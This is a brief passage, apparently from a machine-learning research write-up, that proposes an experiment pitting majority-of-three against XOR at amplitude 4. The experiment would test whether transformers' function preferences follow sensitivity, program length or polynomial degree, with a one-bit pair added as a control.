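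The next experiment would be to train the transformers on the majority of three against XOR at amplitude 4, where sensitivity favours the majority, while program length and polynomial degree both favour XOR. If the transformers followed XOR, either program length or degree could explain it. The experiment should also include the one-bit pair, because a transformer that follows XOR even against a single bit may be responding to something that none of the four measures captures.
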